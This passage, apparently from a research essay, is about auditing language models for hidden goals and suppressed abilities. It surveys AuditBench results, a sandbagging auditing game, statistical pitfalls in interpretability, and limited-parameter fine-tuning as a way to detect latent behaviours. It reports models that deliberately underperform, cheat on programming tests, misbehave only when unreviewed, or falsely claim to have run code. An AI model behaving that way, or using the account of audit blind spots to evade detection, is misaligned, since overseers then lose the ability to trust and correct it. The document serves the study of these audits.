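| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain documents | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped agents somewhat with the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. In other cases the tool worked but the agent failed to use the result. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the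 agents still asked generic questions about puzzles.

### How much a failed search proves

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark doesn't penalise an agent for being suspicious. To certify that a behaviour is gone, an agent must also be able to recognise a model with nothing to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their real ability on certain tests. The others were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart.

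The investigators spent 160 person-hours studying the models' replies and activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so undoing the underperformance was easier than establishing which models had it.

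The value of a clean result depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. An audit that finds such goals 15% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the model has one is then

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%

If the audit found such goals 95% of the time, the same clean result would reduce the chance to about 5%. Repeating the weaker audit 20 times would reduce it as much if the attempts were independent, but attempts with the same tools will probably miss a goal for the same reasons.

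Success rates from contests may not carry over to goals that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural problem could be more spread out. *Diff Mining* cites a similar argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. Contests could also make detection look harder than it is. Taylor and colleagues note that a team that deliberately trains a model to underperform may produce one that is harder to catch than a model that underperforms by accident.

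### Explanations of untrained networks

Investigators can also think they have found a mechanism that isn't there. Méloux and colleagues showed this with BERT, an early language model, after setting its weights to random values so that it held nothing learned from training. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activity that differed between positive and negative reviews. Several components passed the usual test of statistical significance, and a probe predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

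Part of the problem is the number of comparisons. Gaperon-8B has 4,096 numbers in its residual stream at each of 32 layers. If a researcher tested all 131,072 for a link with some property, at the usual 5% threshold, about 6,500 would pass by chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons fixes this, but it doesn't address a probe's success on a network with random weights. Random weights still preserve some information about the words in a review, so a probe can use it even if the network does not.

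Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The simplest test is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With 20 random copies, the real network's result has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of beating them all by luck. Other comparisons randomise a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a copy from partway through training. Each tests for something different, such as whether the information was already present in the embeddings.

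These comparisons don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this the deeper problem, and they want researchers to report every remaining explanation, with its uncertainty and the range of inputs it covers, instead of choosing one. One objection is that the field needs better tools rather than more statistics. They reply that many improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, were statistical remedies introduced one case at a time.

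Barez and colleagues also think the field needs common standards. Their survey proposes a framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms along five dimensions. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

To check whether their tool can detect that French is absent, the makers of the French assistant should compare a model that never learned French with one they know is suppressing it, rather than use random networks. If the tool finds no French in either model, it can't show that the assistant's French is gone, even if it has never found a pattern in a random network.

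### What each view of readability implies

If most of a network's computation is still not understood, nobody can currently certify by inspection that a behaviour is gone. In one of Anthropic's models, 39% of the influence from input to output passed through error nodes that nobody can interpret, and a remnant of French could be there. Inspection would still help catch failed removals.

If neurons have clear functions, as Cammarata believes, the makers could check more directly by listing the neurons that promote French words and comparing their output weights before and after training. Unlike activations, these weights don't depend on the test questions. But the studies of toxicity and unlearning found such weights almost unchanged, so the check would usually show that the ability to produce French remains. To certify that the behaviour is gone, the makers would also have to check attention,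 the few neurons that nobody can explain, and how neurons act together.

People who think partial tools are enough would measure how often their tools miss French in models known to have it, and treat that figure as the remaining risk, rather than require proof that French is gone. This standard is reasonable for French, but not for a behaviour that nobody suspects.

### An experiment that could decide

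A method from November 2026 comes close to the kind of experiment that would help. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how readily a model picks up a behaviour when training can change only a few of its weights. They fine-tune it on blatant examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while updating a random fraction of the adjustable numbers. They then calculate

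(strength of the behaviour after limited training) / (strength after unrestricted training)

A model that already has the behaviour should score higher. The result depends on what fraction of the parameters can be adjusted, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns with too many.

Researchers first tried limited training on five small models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their replies. It distinguished these models from well-behaved controls, which ten kinds of prompt attack had failed to do. The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but only a large search had found prompts that cause this. When training used 5% of the adjustable numbers, the score was 0.64 for pretending to run code. It was 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours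 the search had never observed.

This method tests whether a model is inclined towards a behaviour, not whether it is capable of it. Kane and colleagues designed it for behaviours that a model is already capable of. One of their controls trained Gemma 3 to answer English questions in Greek, which took more adjustable numbers than training it to express distress, a known tendency of that model. The difference meant that the model wasn't inclined to answer in Greek, not that it knew no Greek. Similarly, a low score for the French assistant would not show that its French was gone. The method also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false alarms or fails to detect a behaviour.

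Researchers could test the competing views of readability in a blind trial with many models that never write French in ordinary tests. Some would never have learned French, some would be fresh networks trained to copy a suppressed model, and the rest would be suppressing it, including a few that would write it when given a secret trigger. One team would get labelled neurons, another would get probes and written descriptions, and a third would get only a chat window. No team would know how many models could still write French. The organisers would count how often each team missed suppressed French and how often it reported French that wasn't there, and would check their own labels for the models with relearning tests.

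If the team with labelled neurons made few mistakes and could identify the mechanism in each suppressed model, that would strongly support Cammarata's view. If no single tool was reliable but the tools were reliable in combination, that would support the case for partial tools. If every team did about as well as the one with the chat window, we would still not understand most of the computation that matters here.

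The trial would have to be much larger than the contests so far. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than one suppressed model in ten, a team would have to examine 29 such models and miss none. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in total, including the harmless ones and those from a practice round.
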